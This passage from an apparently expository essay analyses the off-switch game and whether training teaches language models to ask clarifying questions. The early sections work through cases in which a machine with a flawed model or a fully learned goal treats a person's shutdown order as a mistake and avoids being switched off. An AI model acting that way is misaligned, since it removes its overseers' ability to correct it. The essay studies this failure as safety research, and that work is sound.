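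The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. If the person tells it to shut down, it can only interpret the order as one of her occasional mistakes. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. No other case can yield more than 2, so she would be better off without the machine.

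Carey compares this with a machine hard-coded to obey the off switch. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine does something else. She gets 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. That protection is fragile too, since the faulty machine will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey's example uses a wrong reward function, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. Suppose the folder assistant has considered only two possibilities, that the person wants to delete last year's files or that she wants to delete the stale drafts. In fact, a lawyer has told her to keep everything. If she says "don't delete anything", neither possibility explains it, and an assistant that allows for human error may conclude that she misspoke.

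One response is to give the machine a richer model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and more obedient when its model includes irrelevant details. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. They also proposed a way to detect when the model is probably missing something. A robot that starts by giving the person the benefit of the doubt should obey nearly every first order, so if it would disobey one, its model is probably incomplete and it should defer.

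Carey replies that a machine that can detect some errors in its model still can't be corrected when it makes the others. Reasoning about every possible goal would take too much computation, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes of their own. He would rather rely on one small, carefully checked component that obeys shutdown commands than on an entire prior being right. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Milli and colleagues as disagreeing with Carey over whether it is a feature or a bug for a machine to treat shutdown as evidence. They disagree less than this suggests. Both expect models of people to be wrong, and Milli and colleagues want robots to lean towards obedience for that reason. But Carey is right that the off-switch theorem does not protect against a mistake that the machine's own model rules out.

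### When the learning is over

Even with a good model, deference based on uncertainty might not last. An article on the alignment website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it can from the person's behaviour, it learns nothing new from her decisions and has no further reason to defer. It may still be unsure what she wants, but if nothing she says or does would reduce that uncertainty, it makes no difference to what the machine should do. In the formula above, Δ goes to zero or below as σ shrinks.

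If the machine has learned the right goal, acting alone gives the person what she wants, so this is not obviously bad. The worrying case combines it with Carey's. A flaw in the machine's model has led it to the wrong goal, and it has finished learning and now treats her objections as noise, just when she would need the switch.

The usual reply is that uncertainty need not run out, because people change their minds, meet new situations, and bring a new hidden goal to each request. An assistant that has learned that someone keeps budget reports still doesn't know which hotel she wants. This reply seems sufficient for everyday clarifying questions. It is weaker as a guarantee that people will always be able to switch a machine off, because the machine must stay uncertain about something the person's answer would help to settle, and uncertain enough that deferring to her is worthwhile despite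 her mistakes. A designer can't simply set that level of uncertainty. Inflating it artificially would make the machine less useful, and uncertainty that matches the evidence will shrink as more evidence comes in.

### What the machine can see and the person can't

In the off-switch game, the person knows what the plan is worth. Suppose instead that deleting the files is worth 10 if a backup exists and −20 if it doesn't. The assistant can see that there is a backup, but the person can't and thinks the chances are even. She expects the plan to be worth −5, so she rationally refuses. Waiting for her decision yields 0, while acting yields 10.

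The assistant could fix this by telling her about the backup before it asks, provided it can explain the situation briefly and she has reason to believe it. The problem remains when the relevant facts are too numerous or too technical to pass on. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues analyse a version of the game in which each side may know things the other doesn't. They found that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Better communication never lowers the reward the two can achieve together, but a limited amount of it can make the machine defer less. Better explanations may therefore not always make machines easier to correct.

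### Other ways of deciding

If the person is perfectly rational, waiting never turns out worse than acting or switching off, whatever the plan is worth. Almost any sensible decision rule would therefore allow a machine to wait, even if the rule doesn't maximize expected reward. Once the person can make mistakes, the choice of rule matters a great deal. For example, an assistant might judge each option by its worst possible outcome. If there is one chance in a million that she would approve a harmful deletion, the worst outcome of asking is −20, the same as for acting, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is 0. This assistant would drop the plan without asking, even though asking is worth almost 7 on average.

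In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning in the way the theorem about free information assumes. Even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. The first reason matters particularly for trained systems, because nobody writes a decision rule into them and training may not produce the one the theorem assumes.

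The person may not fit the theory either. She might want both to free up space and to keep a complete record, with no fixed way to trade one against the other, and so answer "delete" on Monday and "keep" on Tuesday. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a machine which assumes she ranks everything on a single scale will treat such reversals as mistakes. It will then rate her as less reliable than she is and have less reason to ask her. They propose letting people answer that they can't rank the options, an answer that raters comparing replies for RLHF usually can't give.

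They also propose that obeying an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over success at the task. This no longer derives obedience from uncertainty, at least for the off switch, and is closer to Carey's hard-coded component.

### Getting through to a confident machine

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* deals with a machine that gives the right goal some probability but thinks another is much more likely. A person and a robot have two blocks left to place, one each. One of the two possible shapes needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%.

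She places her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief that she wants the first shape rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, she would have made the first shape impossible herself. If the robot's starting belief in the first shape is below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be.

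A robot that expects the person to signal her goal will instead conclude that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by building upwards, without any disadvantage. The paper proves that, in games of this kind, one round of this reasoning makes the robot certain of the true goal, even if it started out confident in a different one, as long as it gave the true goal some probability.

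The proof makes demanding assumptions. Every goal needs its own signal, sending it must have no downside for the person, and both players must approach perfect rationality. When they are less than perfectly rational, the more closely the robot is assumed to follow its best guess, the more precise the person has to be to overcome its strong initial belief in the wrong goal. Language provides distinct signals that are easy to send more readily than blocks do, so the result is encouraging for assistants that people talk to. It doesn't help with Carey's problem, though, because a goal with a probability of zero stays at zero.

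### Asking selectively

These exceptions mean that an assistant which follows the theory will often not ask. Suppose nine requests in ten are clear enough for it to be 99% sure of its plan, and in the tenth it is 70% sure. The payoffs are those of the worked example, a question costs 1 unit and people always answer correctly. The average reward per request is then:

- 8.83 if it never asks;
- 8.61 if it always asks;
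- 9.33 if it asks only about the unclear requests.

Always asking does worse here than never asking. Mistaken answers would widen the gap, and so would an easy way to undo a wrong deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar when they made a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted. Its incentive to defer rose, but past a certain point its value to the person fell, and it fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from. Dable-Heath and colleagues add that a machine that needs human oversight for every action can't reasonably be called autonomous.

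The theory therefore predicts that an assistant will ask less as it becomes surer of the goal, as mistakes become less serious, as questions become more of a nuisance and, in the simple case of one assistant and one person, as that person's answers become less reliable. A language model that asks for clarification whatever the request does not follow this pattern, so its questions do not confirm the theory, even if they make the model look cautious.

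## The argument for transfer, and whether language-model training meets its conditions

Nobody builds the ideal agent's belief or decision rule into a language model. The argument that the theory still applies depends on how training scores the model. Suppose each training conversation has a new goal that the model can't see, and the final score depends on that goal. The policy with the highest average score then behaves exactly as if it held the correct belief about the goal and asked whenever asking would raise its expected score. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this argument for meta-learning, in which training on many related tasks produces a network that can adapt to a new one without changing its weights.

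### From average score to belief

Training draws a goal θ with probability P(θ), lets the model talk to a simulated user who knows θ, and gives the finished conversation h a score R(h, θ). The average score of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · Σ_h Pr(h | θ, π) · R(h, θ)

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages. Each of the model's messages contributes a factor π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the conversation up to that point, and each of the user's contributes a factor πᴴ(uₜ | hₜ, θ). Only the user's factors depend on θ, because the model can't see it. When Bayes' rule compares how probable h is under different goals, the model's factors are the same for every goal and cancel, leaving

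b(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ πᴴ(uₜ | hₜ, θ)

This is the belief an ideal assistant would compute, one message at a time. Grouping the sum in J by conversation instead of by goal gives

J(π) = Σ_h Pr(h | π) · Σ_θ b(θ | h) · R(h, θ)

The inner sum is the expected score under belief b. At its last step, the best policy must therefore take the action that looks best under b, which earns V(b) on average. One step earlier, asking a question that lowers the score by c earns E[V(bₓ)] − c on average, so the best policy asks if this is more than V(b), which is the theory's rule for asking.

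Counting cases in the folder example gives the same result as Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 practice conversations, suppose 500 users want all of last year's files gone and 500 want only the stale drafts gone. With the earlier figures, 50 of the first group and 200 of the second have just sent a colleague last year's budget report. The model can't tell these 250 conversations apart, so a policy that does well across them has to act as if there were an 80% chance that the user wants only the drafts deleted. Ortega and colleagues describe training samples like these as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

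P(θ) is the mix of goals that developers chose for training, which may not match what real users want. The formula also weights each conversation by its probability, so a conversation that never occurs in training doesn't affect which policy is best. A policy that asks whenever a request contains "old" can therefore also earn the maximum score, if this shortcut never fails in a training conversation. Ortega and colleagues say that a network's accuracy on inputs it hasn't been trained on depends on how well it generalizes.

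Even the ideal policy may be less careful than one would like, because Bayes-optimal agents act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds, as Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. Suppose such an agent must draw a marble from one of two boxes. It knows what every marble in one box is worth, but the other contains blue marbles of unknown value. The agent assigns the blue marbles their average value under its prior and compares the boxes like two ordinary lotteries, whereas many people would avoid the blue marbles just because they don't know what they are worth. Grau-Moya and colleagues made agents similarly wary by showing them how much an ensemble of other networks disagreed, since such networks tend to disagree in new situations. Without something like this, the argument for transfer gives no reason to expect an assistant to ask just because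 a request is unlike anything it has seen.

### What small networks learned

Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. An ideal forecaster needs only to count tosses and heads, and after t tosses with n heads it should give heads a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2). The network's memory states settled into much the same grid of counts, though nobody had programmed it to count.

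In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact solution. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying the less familiar machine is a bit like asking a question, because it may reduce the immediate reward and helps only by improving later choices. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained the bandit agents with a policy-gradient algorithm.

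Across ten training runs per task, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agent. On the bandits, they earned practically the same reward. Mikulik and colleagues then trained another network to translate each trained network's memory into the statistics that the Bayes-optimal agent uses, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. The translated states led to nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks stored more than they needed to. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although only the number of heads and tails matters.

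The translation is weaker evidence than the behaviour. On the bandit tasks, the memory states of untrained networks matched the right statistics about as well as those of trained networks, because a large random network ends up in a different state after almost any history. So finding a statistic in a network's memory doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Bandit tasks are much simpler than language-model training. In a bandit task, one number per machine describes everything hidden from the agent, and the agent has two possible actions and gets feedback at every step. Nobody can list a language model's possible goals, its actions are strings of tokens, its score may arrive only after several turns, and it starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining. Mikulik and colleagues say their conclusion holds if the network can represent the best policy and training converges on it,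 and that either assumption may fail in more complex tasks. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the optimum "very strong".

### What the argument needs

For the argument to apply to a language model, its training has to meet these conditions:

- The model can't see the goal, and whoever answers its questions can.
- The score depends on that same goal.
- The score covers the turns after a question, including the cost of asking.
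- The model can retain what it needs from the conversation.
- The model asks questions during training, so that their consequences affect the score.
- Optimization continues until the policy is close to the best one.

Memory is the easiest of these conditions for a language model to meet, because the model can reread the whole conversation before each reply. Whether training samples enough questions and optimizes far enough depends on the algorithm, and PPO's poor results in Minecraft are a reason not to assume either. The remaining conditions depend on what developers show the model and what they score.

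Much of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward has no hidden goal. A maths problem, for example, normally contains everything needed to solve it. A coding task can have a hidden goal if its instructions are vague and hidden tests check one particular reading of them. But if nobody is there to answer questions, asking earns nothing, and the best policy is to go with the most common reading. In RLHF, raters usually judge replies to requests that somebody else wrote, so the goal that counts is whatever the rater took the request to mean. They also normally judge one reply at a time.

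### One reply or the whole conversation

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and 60% of people have one in mind and 40% the other. A rater gives 1 to an answer that fits her meaning, 0 to one that doesn't, and 0.5 to a clarifying question, because it is sensible but leaves her without an answer. Guessing the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average, so training will favour guessing over asking.

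Now suppose the conversation continues before anyone scores it. The user answers the question, the model gives the right answer, and the score falls by 0.1 because she had to reply. Asking is now worth 0.9. If she can correct a wrong guess, and doing so lowers the score by 0.3, the expected score for guessing also rises, to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

| Policy | Reply rated alone | Whole conversation, no corrections | Whole conversation, with corrections |
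| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the likelier meaning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Ask | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the penalty for a correction were less than 0.25, guessing would be better again. Without corrections, guessing would be better if more than 90% of people had the likelier meaning in mind. Scoring the whole conversation therefore favours asking only where the theory does.

Single-reply ratings can still sometimes favor questions. If a request has three possible meanings, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the best guess gets 0.4 on average, less than the question. A rater might also imagine the rest of the conversation and give the question 0.9, but she would have to predict what the model would do with her answer.

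The result also depends on how developers combine scores. In the version without corrections, 60% of users would still prefer the guess, because it gives them the right answer without a question. A majority vote would therefore choose guessing even if everyone had seen the whole conversation. An average would favor asking, because the other 40% each lose 0.9 from the wrong guess, while the majority each lose only 0.1 from the question.

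### Simulating the next turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, based a training method on this difference. They suspected that raters who see only the next reply prefer complete but presumptuous answers. In one example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed a single meaning of "football" when answering a query about it. Under their method, a user answers the model's question and sees its final answer before judging.

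Each simulated user stands for one correct answer that an annotator gave to a real search query. A question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer scores the share for whom it is right. If three of five users expect one answer and two expect another, a direct answer can score at most 0.6, while a good question can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which amounts to a vanishingly small penalty for asking.

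Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred reply in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In their cleanest comparison, the models always asked, and training differed only in how it ranked the same candidate questions. One ranking came from an ordinary reward model trained on over 3.8 million judgements of single replies, and the other came from simulated outcomes. Llama 3 got an F1 score of 31.5 with imitation alone, 30.9 with the reward model's ranking and 36.5 with the ranking by simulated outcome. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers it finds.) The reward model's ranking improved the other two models but not Llama 3, and ranking by simulated outcome did better for all three.

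Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer chose to ask 56% of the time. Its choices matched human ambiguity labels in 53.7% of cases, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choices at the same rate. They matched somewhat better with whether the query was clear and the model's own direct answer was correct (61.9% against 55.4%). A separate classifier matched the ambiguity labels more often, but following its decisions led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model asks more often when a question is useful, and avoids asking about ambiguous queries when it couldn't use the reply. The theory predicts this pattern, although the margins are small.

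One weakness of the simulation is that its users already know the answer they are looking for. A real person who asks who won the cup knows which cup she means but not who won it. Zhang and colleagues discarded clarifications that contained the answer itself, but subtler hints may have remained. Such hints could partly explain why asking questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries, where there was little to clarify.

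### Longer conversations

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) simulate more of the conversation and use PPO as well as DPO. A language model plays a user with a goal the assistant can't see, such as solving a coding problem or writing an article. The system scores a possible reply by simulating the next few turns several times, judging each resulting conversation against the goal, and averaging the results.

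One of their cases closely resembles the worked example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other reply first asks about choices like these. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for solving the task straight away, because one was wrong and the other hadn't attempted an answer. The question scored much higher once the simulation extended two or three turns ahead.

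Training Llama 3.1 with PPO on these rewards raised its average pass rate on coding problems from 9.3% to 14.0%, and its accuracy on maths problems from 11.0% to 13.0%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions gave 11.0% on code and 12.5% on maths. The best DPO version scored 13.0% on code and 16.5% on maths.

But the reward depends on more than the user's goal. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for length and add a bonus of up to 1 from a language-model judge for qualities such as engagement and interactivity. The model can earn this bonus by asking a question even if the answer makes no difference to the result, so some of the trained model's questions may have little to do with the value of information.

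A test on unfamiliar material is consistent with this. Wu and colleagues gave the model trained on coding questions about short texts, some of them labelled ambiguous. After training, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had become better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, but it also asked for clarification about three times as often on both.

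In a study of 201 people writing documents, Wu and colleagues report that their model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the model asked for information they had already given, which an assistant that kept track of its belief would have had no reason to do.

Scoring whole conversations also requires a realistic penalty for asking questions. Without one, more information never hurts, so a model might ask indefinitely. The benchmark *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes such a penalty. One model, K2-Think V2, worked out what users meant relatively often, but its reward was strongly negative because it took too many turns. GPT 4.1, which doesn't reason at length before replying, came close to the best possible reward, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

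Laidlaw and colleagues outline a more direct way to turn language-model training into an assistance game. Developers would collect a large set of task descriptions to serve as goals. One language model would play a user with one of these tasks, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests. The assistant would have a reason to ask the user questions, particularly if the task was too complicated to describe in a message or two. It would have less reason to deceive the user, because that wouldn't change the judge's verdict.

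This plan has no bonus for seeming interactive and, if the judge is accurate, would meet the conditions about goals and scoring. But the belief used in the derivation depends on πᴴ, the behaviour of whoever answers during training. If simulated users always reply patiently and correctly, the best policy will ask more readily than it should with real people, who make mistakes. Simulated people can be very unrealistic. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of Minecraft players, the two that only maximized reward were by far the worst at predicting what real players did, and models that drew on recordings of people did much better.

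### When the demonstrator knows the goal

Before any reinforcement learning, language models learn by imitating people, who usually know what they want. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem this causes using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of her learns that people open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

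The model's own choices cancelled in the derivation because it made them without seeing θ. The expert's choices depend on θ, so they are evidence about it, and a model that imitates her treats its own guesses as if they were hers. Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with five slot machines and an expert who usually plays the best one. They show three runs of 20 rounds in which the imitator counted its own past choices as evidence, and in two it mostly kept playing a wrong machine. In three other runs, it learned only from the payouts and found the best machine every time.

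Ambiguous requests raise the same problem. If the demonstrators already knew which files to delete, their recordings contain deletions but no questions. If a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a faithful imitator guesses in those proportions and is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always chose the likelier meaning. Teaching the imitator not to treat its guesses as evidence wouldn't make it ask, because the demonstrators never ask.

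Pretraining involves this kind of imitation on an enormous scale, since people wrote most of the text with knowledge and intentions that the model can't observe. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the text makes these clear and potentially a lot where it is ambiguous. To correct the false evidence, they propose letting the model act first and then having the expert show what she would have done at that point. This can't be done with recordings, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

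A model can learn to ask clarifying questions by imitating people who ask them. In *Assistance with Large Language Models*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) had labellers write clarifying questions for 611 vague questions, then reply as users who had meant different specific things. They trained GPT-3 on the 1,771 dialogues this produced and on 12,311 direct answers to clear questions. On vague test questions, the resulting model's final answer was exactly right 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a version that always answered directly. Forcing the resulting model to answer without asking reduced its accuracy to 13.4%, which suggests that the improvement came from the clarifications.

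The model rarely asked about clear questions, but it failed to ask about 44.6% of the vague ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that it had seen too many direct answers, so they trained another version with only 611 of them, making asking and answering equally common in the data. The rate of missed clarifications fell to 7.1%, but the rate of needless ones rose from 1.2% to 12.2%. How readily the model asked depended heavily on the mix of examples, and nothing in the training reflected the downside of asking or how much the answer would help. As they acknowledge, developers of a real assistant wouldn't necessarily know which mix to use. In an assistance game, the reward function would determine how readily the assistant should ask.

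## Whether policy-gradient training finds the asking policy

Even when the scoring is right, policy-gradient training may not find the policy with the highest average score, which is the one the argument for transfer describes. Training learns only from the attempts the model happens to make, rather than comparing all possible policies. If few attempts contain a useful question, or if random variation in the scores hides the benefit of asking, training may settle on a policy that scores reasonably well and never asks.

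### Helping to build an unseen house

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Minecraft game in which a person and an assistant build a house on a small grid, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to work out the plan from what the person builds and corrects. The game therefore tests whether training can find a policy that acts on a belief about the goal, which asking good questions also requires.

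PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't see the plan, the standard version, which used a network with memory, built 0% of the house alongside a simulated player. Removing the memory raised this to 2.2%. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks raised it to 7.2%. But an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game, and it has a reason to stop the person from placing blocks.

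Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. The shared reward depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the plan will often be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so PPO settled on building little or nothing. Under the scoring rule, an assistant that guesses blocks correctly 30% of the time loses 0.4 points per block on average, and it must be right more than half the time to do better than standing still. But an assistant that stands still gets no feedback on its guesses. PPO had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a single noisy reward.

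AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. Its network outputs an action, an expected reward, a probability for each type of block at every position, and a prediction of the person's next action. Training compares the block probabilities with the real plan, so the network can learn about plans even from games in which it built nothing. A search procedure uses the predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, and the network learns to choose the actions that the search ranks highest.

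This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training. So a network can carry out the better policy without search, and PPO's difficulty was in finding that policy.

Imitation didn't find the asking policy either. An assistant that learned from recordings of an expert helper built about 3% of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

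### Questions in smaller games

Reinforcement learning has produced helpful assistants without a separate goal predictor, but in much simpler games. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents, a principal and an assistant, together on a 5-by-5 grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal knew which kind to collect. Each right object added 1 to their shared score and each wrong one subtracted 1. In one version, the principal also lost points for moving. The assistant learned to infer the target from the principal's first moves, or from its lack of movement, and then did most of the collecting. The pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 when the assistant could see the target and 2.0 when it had no memory.

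In another version, something like a question emerged, although nobody had rewarded the assistant for asking or defined what a question was. The agents shared a small L-shaped space with a single object, and each could see only the cells next to its own. In half of the games, the assistant already knew the target, so the principal had little reason to volunteer the information. When the assistant didn't know, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then went to look at the object and took one step closer only if the assistant should collect it.

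This result supports the idea that reward alone can teach an agent to ask. However, Woodward and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each available action, instead of a policy-gradient method. There were only two possible targets, and training took 15 million games over 150,000 updates. The question-asking version had eight possible tasks, and the agents saw all of them in training. When the agents had to work from images, most training runs became unstable, with failure rates of 64% and 75% for the two algorithms tested. The successful assistants did help real people, who scored 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone.

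### The value of a question in a reference game

Language models have an advantage over these agents because they can already phrase a question and understand the reply. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied whether training teaches them when to ask. In its game, a shopper mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant sees a list of the items the shopper could mean. Naming the right item scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The assistant can also ask up to three questions about features such as brand or price, and each question subtracts 0.1. A program that knows the right item answers truthfully.

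With two equally likely items, guessing scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 on average. A question that separates them guarantees a right answer, so asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With only one item, asking lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. With four items, guessing scores −0.5 on average. Asking one question that halves the list and then guessing scores −0.1, and asking a second such question before guessing raises the score to 0.8.

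The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Without further training, it asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that did. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the shopper's cart. Its average score was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it scored when told never to ask.

Training it to imitate a program that knew the right item and always asked the most useful question raised the average to 0.938. Three reinforcement-learning methods then started from this imitation model. The table gives their averages over five runs:

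| Method | Average reward | Asked the right number of questions when two were needed | When three were needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| Chooser with an explicit belief | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

A clear request comes with a list of one item, so a model can tell whether to ask a first question by counting the items. Training on 150 examples was enough for the imitation model to get this right almost every time. The methods differ on the harder decision of when to stop asking.

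One GRPO run accounts for most of that method's shortfall. After about 8,000 practice cases, it stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more. It still averaged 0.881, because only about one case in ten needed a second question. The published averages on a smaller development set imply that one of the five runs never asked about ambiguous requests, which is hard to reconcile with the main test, where all five always asked.

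The imitation model already scored close to the best possible, so the comparison is better evidence about whether GRPO preserves a good asking policy than about whether it can find one. GRPO also made only 38 to 66 updates. A model that is nearly always right produces many groups of attempts with identical scores, which provide no training signal for GRPO. GRPO also gives every message in an attempt equal credit, so it rewards a redundant question as much as a useful one.

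ArCHer trains a second network to estimate the value of each message, which should help with this problem. The trained policy still often answered when it should have asked one more question, although it was improving when training ended.

The chooser was the only one of the three methods to match imitation. Khebour and Krishnaswamy kept the imitation model fixed and had it write one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. The chooser, a small additional network, then picked one of the two. Its input included an explicit belief in the form of a list of the items that the replies had not yet ruled out. It learned from the game's score alone. All five runs averaged 0.940, and over 99% of the choices followed the rule of asking while more than one item was left.

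To see what the chooser relied on, the researchers set its belief features to what they would be if the replies had ruled nothing out. The chooser then asked again in 218 of 272 situations where only one item was actually left, so its choices depended on the belief. But it didn't have to learn to form that belief, because an ordinary program crossed the items off the list.

Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers also tried both asking and answering at every turn of 150 practice cases, so that the chooser could learn from the difference in score. An ordinary policy-gradient method can use that difference only if the model happens to try both.

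### Why rare questions are hard to learn

Suppose training starts from a model that almost never asks. Let p be the probability that it asks about a request with two equally likely meanings, and use the scores from the reference game, so that asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0. The average score is then J = 0.9p. A network sets such a probability through some adjustable quantity z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient that training follows is

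dJ/dz = 0.9 · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.225. At p = 0.01, it is about 0.009, or 25 times smaller, even though a question is worth just as much. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes these numbers, but it still needs attempts that contain questions. With five attempts per request and p = 0.01, about 95% of groups contain no questions.

The model must also use the reply well. Suppose it does so with probability u and otherwise guesses. It is then right with probability (1 + u)/2, so the expected score for asking is u − 0.1. If u is below 0.1, guessing scores better, and training will discourage questions before the model has learned to use the answers. A similar problem arose with PPO in Minecraft, where building was worthwhile only if the assistant could already predict the plan.

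### Outcome reward and ambiguity labels

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about which rewards teach a language model to ask. It uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the requests are ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for an "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the intended meaning.

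The model first imitated about 1,300 sample conversations but still never asked when tested. These tests always used its most probable output, so it may occasionally have asked during training, when it could also sample less probable ones. Li and colleagues then compared four rewards, all of which scored how closely the model's final answer matched the correct one. Two also used ambiguity labels, adding 0.3 for asking about a request labelled ambiguous and subtracting 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request.

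Another optional part rewarded informative questions. It measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model gave to the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The results after up to 300 updates were:

| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score (out of 100) |
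| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Final answer and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

With outcome reward alone, the model learned to ask more often about ambiguous requests than about clear ones, but it still answered more than nine in ten ambiguous requests without asking. GRPO missed a better policy, since the model trained with ambiguity labels scored higher on the answer measure that the outcome-only model was trained to maximize (74.4 against 68.3). The outcome-only model's low rate of asking therefore cannot be explained by questions being of little use.

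Adding the information-gain reward made little difference to how often the model asked, because it can reward only questions that the model already asks. The labels give feedback even on attempts without a question, by penalizing the model for not asking about an ambiguous request. Without the labels, roughly twice as many questions failed. Often the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply instead of waiting for it.

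However, an ambiguity label records whether an annotator found the request ambiguous, regardless of what the model knows, so a model can earn the reward by responding to cues in the request as easily as by asking when it is uncertain. Rewarding the model based on these labels also didn't prevent needless questions. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, about six in ten questions from the model trained with all three rewards were about clear requests.

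Li and colleagues trained each version only once, but changing the size of the label bonus gives some idea of how much the results can vary. The full model asked for clarification on 68% of ambiguous requests with a bonus of 0.1, 87% with 0.3 and 79% with 0.5. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the difference between 8.7% and 17.1%, but is unlikely to explain the one between 8.7% and 76.3%.

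### Rewarding the questions themselves

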